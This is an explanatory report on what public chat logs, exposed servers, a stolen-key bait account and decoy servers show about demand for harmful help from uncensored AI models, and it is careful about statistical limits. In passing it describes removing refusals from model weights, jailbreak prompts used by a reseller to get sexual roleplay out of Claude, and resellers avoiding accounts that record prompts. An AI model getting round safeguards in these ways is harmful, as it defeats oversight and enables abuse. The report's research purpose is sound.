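# What public logs of uncensored AI models show about demand for harmful help

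## The question and the records that bear on it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, AI programs that take in text and write a reply. The companies that run these chatbots train them to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and keep most records of users' messages private. Other models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and change them. People have modified some of these to make uncensored models, which rarely refuse a request. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

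Knowing what people ask of a model that will answer almost anything helps in estimating how much AI adds to crime, abuse or terrorism. The evidence comes from public logs, which let outsiders study real prompts (the messages users send) or counts drawn from them.

### Latent demand

A service that refuses harmful requests tends to receive fewer of them. Some people leave after one refusal, and others never ask because they have heard that the service refuses such requests. Its records therefore understate how much harmful help its users want, and the gap may well be largest where refusals are most effective.

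No log directly measures latent demand, which is what people would ask of a model if it never refused and nobody were watching. Every log comes from an actual model with its own pattern of refusals, and somebody could read whatever was logged.

Let d be the share of users who would make a harmful request under those ideal conditions, and h the share of those users who hold back on the service that keeps the log. The log then contains harmful requests from a share d(1 − h) of users. If that share is 1%, d could be 2% with half of these people holding back, or 10% with nine in ten holding back, and the log is equally consistent with both.

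*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides a hint about h. The dataset contains a million conversations from a free website that offered 25 models. A moderation classifier, a program that labels text as sexual, hateful, violent and so on, checked every message. It flagged something the user wrote in 831 of 29,971 conversations (2.8%) with Llama-2-13B-chat, a model with heavy safety training, and in 7,083 of 31,111 (22.8%) with Vicuna-33B, which had no such training.

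Other figures from the same website cast doubt on suppressed demand as the explanation for that gap. Vicuna-13B, which was just as unguarded and by far the most used model there, had a flagged rate of 3.2%, while GPT-4, which did refuse requests, had a rate of 5.0%. Visitors could also pick their model, so people who wanted explicit or violent text may have gathered at Vicuna-33B. The counts also include duplicate conversations, and some of the site's traffic looked scripted. Flagged text clearly clustered around one model, but these numbers don't show how much of it came from people asking for more because the model allowed more.

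Refusals can also raise a count of messages, though not a count of people, because a user who is refused may reword the question or write a jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024, and about a quarter had tried to get past a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to chatbots' safeguards, flat refusals drew the most negative reactions, which could lead users to leave or to try again.

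The "nobody watching" half of the definition concerns privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents viewed chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than the contents of email. But the questions people withhold may be harmless. One participant in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbot advice on health and relationships, tried not to leave a record because they feared the government was tracking transgender people. Other participants felt that a chatbot was more private than a human listener. Latent demand therefore includes many questions that are merely embarrassing or personal, and a gap in a log is no evidence that the missing questions were dangerous.

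### Text, violation, request and intention

A single percentage for "harmful use" can refer to any of four things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Offensive text, such as slurs, threats or gore, is likely to insult or upset a reader. It often appears in conversations with no harmful purpose, as when someone pastes in an abusive email and asks how to answer it. It overlaps only partly with text that breaks a provider's rules, because rules differ. An erotic story about adults may break one company's rules but not another's. A jailbreak prompt can also break the rules without containing a rude word. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), from the group behind the same free website, is a dataset of 10,166 entries drawn from real use. Of these, 7.18% were labeled toxic and 1.78% were labeled jailbreaks.

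A request for harmful help is a request for something that would help someone carry out a harmful act, such as working malware or a script for a scam call. These requests can be polite, so a classifier built to detect hateful or sexual language may miss them.

The text of a prompt rarely shows whether the person intends to carry out the act. The people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who pushed past refusals often did so out of curiosity, for fun, or because they wanted information. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research the explosives needed to destroy a particular building. It also cites a terrorism researcher who said that police may use modified models to simulate possible attacks. Both users could type the same question, and a log of prompts would not include the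 chat room that revealed the first user's intent.

Requests also differ in how close they are to harm. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) put decoy image-editing tools on Hugging Face for a week. The tools logged what visitors asked for and returned only an error message. Of 1,081 distinct submissions, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. It is unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. If a picture showed a real person who had not consented, the edited image would itself have been the abuse, so asking for it was already an attempt. By contrast, someone who asks how to make explosives still has to obtain the materials, get the device to work and decide to use it.

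Security researchers use a threat model to describe who might do harm, by what steps, and where AI would help them. They use the term uplift for how much a model raises a person's chance of doing harm above what that person could manage by other means. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for making uncensored models, told NPR that AI is an information system similar to a search engine. If that is right for a given task, uplift on that task is close to zero, however many people ask for help with it. Logs provide evidence of how many people ask and what they ask for. They can't measure uplift, because that requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and a log contains only people who have it.

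### What makes a model uncensored

A chatbot's refusals come from several sources. Training builds a tendency to refuse into the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The operator usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Many services also run separate filters on users' messages and the model's replies.

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them to remove most of its tendency to refuse requests. 10a Labs used this narrow sense of "uncensored" for its count, which did not consider filters outside the model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified open-weight models.

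An operator can partly uncensor a service without altering the model by using a system prompt that permits, for example, explicit or violent fiction. Leaving out filters also allows more content through, especially if the model rarely refuses requests. Free demonstration tools usually omit filters. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to review the code of the most-liked image and video tools on Hugging Face, and found evidence of output checks in 3% of them and of input checks in none.

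The broad sense of "uncensored" is more useful for questions about demand, because a user who gets an answer has no reason to care which layer of the system allowed it. In this sense, a model is uncensored if somebody has altered or configured it so that it rarely refuses.

Jailbreak prompts are outside the scope of this report. They come from the user, often take some skill to write, and can be blocked by a provider that spots them, whereas an altered model stays altered in every copy. An attempted jailbreak also appears in the provider's records, but no provider receives anything when someone runs an altered model on a laptop.

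### Who can see what people ask

Most people use a model through a frontend, the website or app where they type. The company behind the frontend may send the text to a model that someone else runs, and each party can keep a record. Text typed into a downloaded model doesn't pass through these parties, so the model's developer can't monitor what users ask.

That leaves outsiders with four kinds of record. Donated chats come from websites that let people use a model for free if they agree to release their conversations; the best known collections are WildChat, whose users talked to ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Exposed prompts come from badly configured servers, such as the 117 addresses where UpGuard (2025), a security company, could read users' text without a password. Voluntarily shared chats are conversations that users turned into public web pages. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered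 142,808 of them from five chatbot services for *ShareChat*. Usage counts without text show how heavily people use each model. For *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) drew such counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models.

| Record | Who could see the text | The user's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Donated chats | The website, the model's provider, and whoever obtains the released data | Agreed before typing |
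| Exposed prompts | The server's owner and any stranger who found the address | Probably unaware |
| Shared chats | The chatbot company, then anyone with the link | Chose to publish afterwards |
| Usage counts | The companies that handle the request; the researchers saw none | Could opt in to automatic topic labels for a discount |

The timing of users' consent affects what a log contains. Yan and colleagues point out that people who know they are being watched may change what they ask, and that chats shared after the fact avoid this problem. But users then decide which conversations anyone sees. This selection may affect the flagged rate, which is the share of turns, conversations or users that a classifier marks as harmful. A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9% of user turns in the shared chats, against 6.05% in WildChat. People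 may keep their worst conversations off the web, though the two collections also differ in which chatbots they cover. Selection can also raise the flagged rate. The documentation of *sharetrawl*, a newer collection with 244,484 shared conversations as of September 2026, includes a warning that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

Usage counts avoid the problem of a self-selected excerpt but leave out almost everything else about the conversations. Aubakirova and colleagues had data on more than 100 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) but no access to the prompts. Their topic figures come from software that sorted about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had opted in. The "roleplay" category combines role-playing games with adult content, so a high figure for roleplay doesn't show how much of it was adult content.

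The best-known donated logs are also limited because they come from mainstream models behind anonymous websites. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, as does its newer release, which runs to July 2025 according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). Zheng and colleagues included some models without safety training, but these date from 2023 and are very weak by present standards. Visitors to their site could chat without registering. Such sites let people chat anonymously but left most refusals in place, so their logs come closer to showing what people ask when nobody is watching than what they ask when a model never refuses. Even then, visitors had agreed to let others read their chats.

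Few large public logs of truly uncensored models exist. Many people run these models on their own machines, so nobody else has a record of what they ask. The marketplaces that publish usage data have carried few of them. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 models on OpenRouter. Bouchaud and Semenzin built their decoys because there was no dataset of real prompts from Hugging Face users.

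## Chats donated through free websites

The two best-known collections of donated chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each hold about a million conversations from a little over 200,000 IP addresses. Both date from 2023 and early 2024, when models could do far less than they can now. Their rates of flagged conversations are therefore a baseline for later logs but a poor guide to what people ask today.

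### Building WildChat

In April 2023, Zhao, Ren and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on its GPT-4 (*WildChat*, 2024). Users didn't need an account. The researchers suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, which helps explain why it accounts for only about 24% of the conversations.

Visitors first saw an agreement that listed what the site might record (their messages, the replies, and technical details of their device and connection) and explained that the data could go to third parties or appear in public. After accepting it, they got a pop-up that read "I agree that my data may be published or shared." Only those who clicked OK reached the chatbot. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study that draws on these chats, calls the pop-up the clearest part of the process but acknowledges that many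 ethical questions remain about analysing the chats. The pop-up gave people with something to hide a good reason to leave, but it didn't deter everyone, since the log contains a lot of explicit text.

The site recorded 2,713,695 exchanges, each with a user's message, the model's reply and everything said earlier in the conversation. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt whole conversations by linking exchanges whose earlier text, IP address and browser details matched. They relaxed the address requirement where necessary, because some people's addresses changed partway through. This gave them 1,054,528 conversations. They withheld 14,743 for a benchmark and released the other 1,039,785, which came from 204,736 IP addresses and date from April 9, 2023 to the end of April 2024.

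Before the release, software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses in at least ten languages. The researchers also looked up the country and state for each IP address, then replaced the address with a hash, a string of characters that is always the same for a given address but is hard to turn back into it. Anyone studying the log can therefore link conversations from the same address without knowing the address, and can roughly count users as well as messages.

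WildChat's chatbots were free and anonymous but not uncensored, because OpenAI had trained both models to refuse some requests. Many visitors pasted in jailbreak prompts that were circulating online to get around the refusals. OpenAI's own moderation classifier still flagged 5.18% of the chatbots' replies, not far below the rate for users' messages.

### What the classifiers flagged in WildChat

Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers over the log. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user turns. Detoxify, an open-source program that detects rude, abusive or sexually explicit text, flagged 8.12%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%, so the measured rate depends heavily on the tool.

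Of the user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.51% were sexual, or 5.35% of all user turns. The tool flagged about 0.7% of all user turns only for other reasons, such as violence or harassment.

The paper also gives a breakdown by category, again from OpenAI's tool:

| Category | Share of WildChat turns |
|---|---|
| Sexual | 5.93% |
| Violence | 0.79% |
| Harassment | 0.70% |
| Hate | 0.14% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% |

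The 5.93% figure is inconsistent with the other two. If 5.93% of user turns were sexual and the tool flagged 6.05% in all, then 98% of flagged user turns would be sexual, not 88.51%. The 5.93% can only be right if the table counts something other than user turns. It might count exchanges in which the tool flagged either the message or the reply, since the paper elsewhere uses "turn" for the two together, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. For what users wrote, 5.35% is the safer figure.

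The list of categories matters more than this discrepancy. It has no entry for fraud, hacking or drugs, so the headline rate mainly measures how much sexual text people wrote on an anonymous website and is very weak evidence of how many wanted help with a crime.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues collected their million conversations between April and August 2023, on a website that also hosted Chatbot Arena, a public contest between AI models. Visitors could talk to a single model, compare two of their choice side by side, or start a "battle" between two models whose names the site hid. All visitors had to accept terms of use that allowed the researchers to release the conversations. The team tried to remove conversations containing personal details but deliberately kept unsafe and repetitive ones. The dataset contains conversations from 210,479 IP addresses.

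Models refused less here than in WildChat. The site's default model was Vicuna, and almost half of the conversations (490,712) used the unguarded Vicuna-13B.

OpenAI's tool flagged at least one message, from the user or the model, in 54,427 conversations (5.4%):

| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of all flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% |
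| Violence | 9,499 | 17% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a conversation can fall into several categories. Zheng and colleagues expected the true amount of harmful content to be higher, since they found many examples that the tool had missed.

This 5.4% isn't comparable with WildChat's 6.05%, because the LMSYS figure is a share of conversations and includes the models' replies, while the WildChat figure is a share of user turns. Zhao and colleagues compared user turns in both datasets and found that the tool flagged 3.08% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but they used a random sample of only 1,000 examples. If each example was a conversation of average length, the sample held about 2,000 user messages, of which roughly 60 were flagged. Chance alone could then put the result anywhere between about 2.3% and 3.8%.

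In September 2026, Zeng, Hasan and He published a far larger count in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, covering all 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and using the labels from OpenAI's tool that come with the dataset. The tool had flagged 3.65% of the 1,498,473 user turns. WildChat's rate is still well above that, although it covers every language and the LMSYS figure covers only English.

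The site whose models refused more had the higher flagged rate, which is not what we would expect if refusals were the main thing holding harmful requests down. This could have many causes. The sites drew different visitors, who came for different purposes, and someone who wants an erotic story may choose a model that writes well but sometimes refuses over one that writes badly but never refuses. Comparing two logs like these therefore can't isolate the effect of refusals on what people ask.

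The gap also comes entirely from sexual text. In the English LMSYS conversations, the tool labeled 2.58% of user turns as sexual, which leaves 1.07% flagged only for other reasons. The corresponding figure in WildChat is about 0.7%, so WildChat has more flagged text overall but less of the non-sexual kind. Much of the non-sexual flagged text in LMSYS was rather artificial. When Zeng and colleagues inspected turns labeled as harassment or hate, the most common pattern was a stock prompt asking the model to speak as a member of some group and say something toxic. People presumably send such prompts to see what a model will do, and probably few of them had much use for the answer.

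### Opening messages

Zeng and colleagues mainly studied how people treat the model itself. They searched the user turns for word patterns typical of insults, threats, jailbreak prompts and pressure for sexual content, then compared the matches with the labels from OpenAI's tool. At least one of the two methods flagged 4.96% of user turns, but they mostly flagged different messages.

To estimate how often users mistreated the model, the researchers started with the 3.00% of turns that matched a word pattern or carried a harassment or hate label. They had an AI model judge samples of these turns, then corrected for false alarms, which lowered the estimate to 0.90% of user turns. That number could be too low, since a human reader who checked 29 turns that neither method had flagged found mistreatment in four of them. It also doesn't measure demand for harmful help, because insulting a chatbot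 harms nobody else. But the study's findings on timing and on differences between models are useful for interpreting any log of this kind.

Flagged text was most common at the start of conversations. OpenAI's tool flagged 4.03% of opening messages and 3.25% of later ones. For harassment and hate alone, the rate fell from 1.44% in the first message to 0.50% in the second. Jailbreak prompts and other attempts to pressure the model also fell, from 1.14% to 0.53%. Insults, threats and swearing rose from 0.84% in the first message to 1.25% by the twelfth, perhaps because people were losing patience.

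Zeng and colleagues conclude that people who are testing models send explicit and adversarial prompts early in a conversation. They paste in a prepared prompt to see what happens, whereas someone who wanted to write erotica with the model would tend to keep producing flagged messages as the story developed. The amount of copying supports this reading, since the 6,403 messages that matched the word patterns for jailbreaks contained only 2,199 distinct texts.

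The effect on a flagged rate can be large. Just over half of all user turns in the English LMSYS conversations are opening messages, so the messages people use to try out a model count heavily in the total. A log of longer working sessions would probably have a lower rate, even if it came from the same people. How much lower is unknown, because the study had no log of ordinary chatbot use for comparison.

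### Differences between models

The flagged rate also varied widely between models on the same website. Zeng and colleagues compared the 24 models with at least 2,000 English conversations each, counting conversations in which a user turn was labeled as harassment or hate. The share ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, to about thirteen times that, 7.21%, for FastChat-T5, a small open-weight model.

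This difference could arise because a model provokes bad behaviour by answering badly, or because it attracts people who were going to behave badly anyway. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at opening messages, which users write before the model replies. The rate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models in opening messages, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% in messages that followed a reply. Most of the difference was therefore present before the model replied. The gap between opening and later messages narrowed when the researchers removed repeated opening prompts, but it did not disappear.

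The result rules out the simple reading in which the same visitors went to every model and then asked for more harmful help wherever the model allowed it. Refusals could still affect demand, because people who expect a refusal may take their request to a laxer model, and that choice would show up as a difference in opening messages.

The rates also don't follow a clear pattern. Llama-2-7B-chat, a heavily safety-trained model, was near the bottom at 0.56%, as one would expect. But Vicuna-7B was only slightly higher at 0.77%, and ChatGLM-6B, which its developers had tuned for chat, was near the top at 4.28%. The released data doesn't mark which conversations were battles, in which visitors couldn't see which models they were using, so it is impossible to tell how far people chose models to suit their prompts or wrote prompts to suit the models.

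A model's popularity with one kind of visitor can shift the total for the whole log. Vicuna-33B handled about 3% of all LMSYS conversations, but its conversations containing flagged user text make up 13% of the site's flagged total. If the site had never offered that model, the overall flagged rate would have been noticeably lower, unless those users had gone to another model there.

The models' replies show the effect of refusals more directly, and safety training clearly changed what people received. Zheng and colleagues report that the tool flagged Vicuna-33B's text in 6,721 conversations, nearly as many as the 7,083 in which it flagged the user's. For Llama-2-13B-chat, it flagged the user's text in 831 conversations and the model's in just 53. GPT-4 was in between, with flagged user text in 368 conversations and flagged model text in 109.

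Refusals may also have affected what users wrote next. Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of the next user turn matching one of their word patterns were about twice as high after a refusal as after other replies, adjusting for the reply's length and place in the conversation. Some of this is because people who are already hostile tend to stay hostile and to get refused. After also adjusting for hostility in the user's previous message, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The study is observational, so it can't show that the refusals caused the reaction, but the result is consistent with the idea that refusals can inflate a count of messages.

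Users also wrote hostile messages more often after the model apologised (3.16% of apologies) than after its other replies (1.66%). Yet models that apologised more got less hostility after their replies. Comparing averages between models can therefore show the opposite of what happens within conversations, which is another reason to be careful with rankings of models by flagged rate.

### The later WildChat release

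The WildChat team kept its service running and later published WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 31, 2025. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, a 2026 study that used the data to train simulated users, reports that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, account for 90% of the conversations in the standard version. The release extends the record by more than a year and covers a newer generation of models, but it is no closer to a record of uncensored use.

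The full version of WildChat-4.8M has about 4.7 million conversations, but the standard version has 3.20 million because the publishers removed 1.54 million that they classed as toxic. They filtered the original WildChat in the same way, leaving 838,000 conversations in its standard version. A study based on a standard version will find little harmful text because most of it has already been removed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) used the standard version of WildChat-4.8M and put just 0.4% of conversations in the "adult" category among users active on ten days or fewer.

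The removed conversations make up about 32% of the full WildChat-4.8M, compared with about 19% of the original collection. Both shares are far above the 10.46% of user turns that were flagged, because one flagged message from either side is enough to remove a whole conversation. Harmful or explicit conversations may have become much more common on the site after the first release, but the publishers may also have applied a different test the second time, and automated traffic could account for much of the rise.

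Much of the traffic was certainly automated. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of conversations in the standard version began with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, set up a chatbot character for an online gaming group. Another, with 145,547, turned short ideas into instructions for an image generator. Someone had evidently connected the free service to other software, and one such program can produce more conversations than thousands of individual visitors. If similar programs were producing sexual roleplay, they could have added hundreds of thousands of flagged conversations, but nobody has published a count of such templates in the removed portion.

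Most of this traffic arrived in huge spikes after September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore excluded everything from that month on from their main analysis, which left only about four months of data after the end of the original WildChat.

The simulated-users study filtered the data differently and reached a similar result. Removing duplicates and conversations already in the original release left 2,110,103 conversations, of which 1,016,665 were in English. The researchers then discarded every conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times, which left 247,830. This removed 76% of the English conversations, compared with 36% when the same filter was applied to the original WildChat. The filter is strict and will have removed some conversations from real people who copied a popular prompt. Even so, WildChat-4.8M has only a small fraction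 of the new, natural English conversations its name suggests.

ShareChat is a useful recent check on flagged text because its conversations come from ordinary chatbot services rather than a free website. Yan and colleagues found toxic user text in 6.8% to 9.7% of them, depending on the classifier. The rate was about 3% to 4% on Perplexity, an AI search service, and 11% to 13% on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users chose which conversations to share, which makes the overall rate hard to interpret, but the differences between services resemble those between models in LMSYS-Chat-1M and have persisted into a newer generation of chatbots.

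## Records from uncensored models themselves

Few records exist of what people send to uncensored models, and most of them came from security mistakes or theft. The users hadn't agreed to let strangers read their messages, so they had less reason to hold back than people who donate their chats. But each record covers a narrow group of people, and automated programs produced most of the traffic in one of the largest records.

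### UpGuard's scan of open servers

Hobbyists often run open-weight models with llama.cpp, a free program that can act as a server, letting other devices use the model over the internet. One optional feature shows the server's prompts to anyone who connects. The program's developers strongly advise against turning it on in a working service. In March 2025, UpGuard found about 400 llama.cpp servers on the open internet at any given time, and 117 of them let strangers read their prompts.

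On 50 of the 117, the latest prompt was a stock physics question for testing models, and another 44 had no prompt. The remaining 23 included several with more test material, such as identical requests for multiple-choice quizzes. The three with by far the longest prompts were all running elaborate erotic roleplay, each with a different open-weight model. UpGuard didn't test whether these models ever refused, but the long explicit chats suggest they seldom did.

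Two of the three servers kept receiving new prompts. UpGuard read both once a minute for 24 hours and removed duplicates, which left 952 unique messages, or about 40 an hour. This count excludes messages that appeared and disappeared between readings. To count scenarios, UpGuard compared the first 100 characters of each message, which normally came from the system prompt that set up the story. It found 108 scenarios, five of which involved children. The busiest scenario had 150 messages.

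Five of the 108 scenarios, or 4.6%, were of this kind. A standard 95% interval would put the share in a much larger pool between roughly 2% and 10%, but that assumes the scenarios were independent draws from the pool. They weren't, because they came from only two servers and an unknown number of people, and someone who plays one scenario of this kind is probably more likely than others to play a second. If a single person was behind all five, UpGuard found only one such user, and the calculation would count that person five times.

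Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of items in a group, and ρ measures how alike items in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than items from different groups) to 1 (identical). With two servers, m is 54. Even a small ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of 3.65, so the 108 scenarios would carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 1% to 19%. The 0.05 is only an illustration, because UpGuard doesn't report how the five scenarios were divided between the servers, and two servers are too few to estimate ρ anyway.

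Even the wider interval would apply only to servers like these two, which UpGuard followed because they were busy and running erotic roleplay. The 4.6% is a share of erotic roleplay scenarios, not of all requests to uncensored models or of the people who use them. Other services may differ greatly. The developer of Seewa.AI, a small companion app, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that his moderation tool had flagged one conversation out of thousands as possible child sexual abuse material. The Bureau couldn't vouch for that exchange, and a tool's flags aren't comparable with UpGuard's reading of the text.

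The number of scenarios is also rough. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) quotes a general instruction from one of the system prompts, which is 99 characters long and names the user's character. If several stories opened with that line, UpGuard's method would have counted them as one. It would also have counted one story as two if its opening had been slightly edited.

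It is also unclear who wrote the scenarios. Greg Pollock, UpGuard's research director, told WIRED that the servers probably belonged to individuals rather than companies, and that some characters might also be on public companion sites. Users may therefore have picked ready-made scenarios. Picking one still shows some interest in it, but perhaps less than writing a scenario of several hundred words would.

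### Permiso's bait account

A much larger record comes from the resale of stolen access to AI models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a service called Bedrock that sells customers access to models from several developers and bills them by use. A thief with a customer's access key can use the models at that customer's expense. The security company Permiso had seen this happen to several clients, but none had turned on the setting that records prompts, so Permiso couldn't tell what the thieves wanted.

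Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* (October 2024) describes how the company set up its own account with recording switched on. On June 25, 2024, it left a key to the account in a file on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Strangers tried to use the key within minutes, and over the next six weeks attempts came from twelve networks. On August 5 one user's activity rose sharply, and AWS blocked it about 35 hours later. In two days Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful calls to the models, nearly all from one IP address in Moldova. According to Krebs on Security (2024), a cybersecurity news site, the experiment cost Permiso $3,500, which works out to less than five cents a call.

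The prompts showed that someone was using the key to run a roleplay chatbot service. Permiso describes almost all the calls as sexual and a small percentage as involving child sexual exploitation, but gives no exact figure for either. Ian Ahl, who led the research, told Krebs on Security that much of the roleplay was harmless, but some depicted rape or child sexual abuse.

The thieves mostly used Anthropic's Claude, and the service relied on jailbreak prompts to get past Claude's refusals. The service was uncensored in the broad sense, even though Claude itself was not, because customers who wanted explicit roleplay could get it.

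The "almost all" finding describes use of one business that sold sexual roleplay, so it can't be generalized to everyone who uses an unrestricted model. Someone who wanted working malware would have had little reason to go there. The number of customers is also unknown. An IP address in WildChat roughly corresponds to a user, but here the single address belonged to the reseller's system and doesn't distinguish its customers. There were about 1,500 customers if they averaged 50 calls each over the two days, but only 150 if they averaged 500.

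Permiso's method also missed the more careful resellers. A popular program for sharing stolen keys checks whether an account records prompts and, by default, won't use one that does. Ahl told Krebs on Security that at least some thieves avoid accounts that record prompts because they don't want anyone to see what they are doing. The careful resellers' customers may ask for worse things than Permiso recorded, or for much the same, since a reseller has good reason to avoid detection either way.

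Almost every character name that Permiso looked up also appeared on Chub, a site where people share roleplay characters. Chub said that its models run on its own infrastructure and denied any part in the thefts. The overlap fits Pollock's impression that the same ready-made characters appear on many services.

### Private stories from AI Dungeon

An older leak gives a better idea of how common sexual content was across many users of one service. AI Dungeon is a game in which players type what their character does and a language model continues the story. In April 2021 a security researcher known as AetherDevSecOps found a flaw that exposed players' private stories and collected every story begun over four days. *2021 API Vulnerability*, a notice from the game's maker, Latitude, confirms the access and the dates.

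The researcher's own account, *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), describes starting with 343,000 stories. The researcher removed multiplayer games, copied stories, ready-made openings and everything the model wrote, and kept no more than five stories per user. This left 188,000 stories with 3.9 million entries that players had typed. A program then searched the entries and marked a story as explicit if it found words with only a sexual meaning, and as "not safe for work" (NSFW) if it found words that can also have a non-sexual meaning. It classed 31.4% of the stories as explicit and 46.3% as NSFW, a category that includes the explicit ones.

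The researcher calls both figures lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete. That is reasonable for the explicit stories but less convincing for the NSFW figure, because ambiguous words also appear in innocent stories. A single matching word marked a whole story, and the average story had about 21 player entries, so the share of entries with sexual content was probably much lower. The researcher also writes that almost half of the game's users were involved with NSFW stories, but the analysis counted stories, and the same player could account for up to five of them.

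AI Dungeon's logs nevertheless reflect latent demand better than most. Players thought their stories were private, and the researcher finished collecting data before the game's new content filter went live on April 27. The cap of five also kept the heaviest players from dominating the result, a safeguard that UpGuard's and Permiso's counts lacked. The main limit is that people came to the game to make up stories, and the word lists weren't designed to find requests for practical help with a crime. The result shows that sexual fiction was very popular with players who had a private and largely unfiltered storytelling model, but not what the same people would have asked a capable general assistant.

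### Decoy servers and automated traffic

Ollama, another free program for running open-weight models, is far more common on the open internet than llama.cpp. It has no password protection by default, so a stranger who finds an open server can usually send it prompts. To see who does this, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built Ollure for their paper *OllamaDrama*. Ollure is a decoy that imitates an Ollama server but has no model behind it. They ran four copies, two with a cloud company and two on a university network, for 84 days from June 29 to September 20, 2026. The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 IP addresses.

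About 79% of the interactions only asked which models or which version of the software the server had. Roughly 56,000 contained a prompt or were at least addressed to the parts of the server that take one:

| Kind of prompt | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 31,703 | 56.8% |
| Unsorted, such as "ping" or random strings | 7,186 | 12.9% |
| Repeating a word or number | 5,687 | 10.2% |
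| Questions about the model or server | 4,148 | 7.4% |
| Greetings | 2,988 | 5.4% |
| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 | 3.6% |
| Reversing a string of letters | 1,536 | 2.8% |
| Memory tests, persona instructions, requests for earlier text, and blanks | 493 | 0.9% |
| Coding | 51 | 0.1% |
| Toxic | 19 | 0.03% |

Elzer and colleagues think simple prompts, such as requests to multiply seven by eight, were probably checks on whether the server worked and which model it was running. A few programs sent most of these prompts, and one IP address alone sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total.

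The 19 toxic prompts, which included requests for instructions to make methamphetamine, contained at most nine different texts. Elzer and colleagues describe them as tests of the model's safeguards. They found the number remarkably low, given that visitors also tried 501 times to download "abliterated" models, whose weights have been changed to uncensor them. Those attempts could have come from somebody who wanted harmful answers, somebody stocking a server for resale, or a script working through a list of popular models.

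Ollure's records don't show that people on open servers rarely want harmful help. Two of the decoys gave the same reply to every prompt, and the other two could handle only sums, repetition and a list of common questions, so anyone who wanted a useful answer would soon have given up. Ollure therefore recorded people and programs checking out a server, but not what they might have gone on to do with a working one. That later use can look very different. Permiso reports that after six weeks of small-scale attempts, one user suddenly made tens of thousands of calls.

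The flagged rate in this kind of traffic varies widely depending on what is counted. Toxic prompts made up 0.03% of all prompts in the table, and 0.9% of those in the categories where somebody might have wanted the answer (general knowledge, creative writing, coding and toxic). If repeated texts in those categories are counted only once, the share is about one in eight. None of these figures measures human demand, because nobody knows how many of the prompts were typed by people who hoped to use the reply.

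Researchers also add to the traffic. For *Ollama Drama*, the internet-scanning company Censys sent two questions to each of 10,600 open Ollama servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* reports that another set of decoys recorded 91,403 sessions. One campaign in that traffic sent basic questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 AI services.

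Traffic on an open server mixes prompts from its intended users with prompts from strangers who found it. UpGuard's two roleplay servers probably showed mainly prompts from intended users, while Ollure could only attract strangers. Anyone using a server's log as evidence of demand would have to separate the two groups and remove automated tests. Looking for repeated prompts helps identify the tests, but it isn't enough, since the 1,536 requests to reverse a string contained 1,531 different texts.

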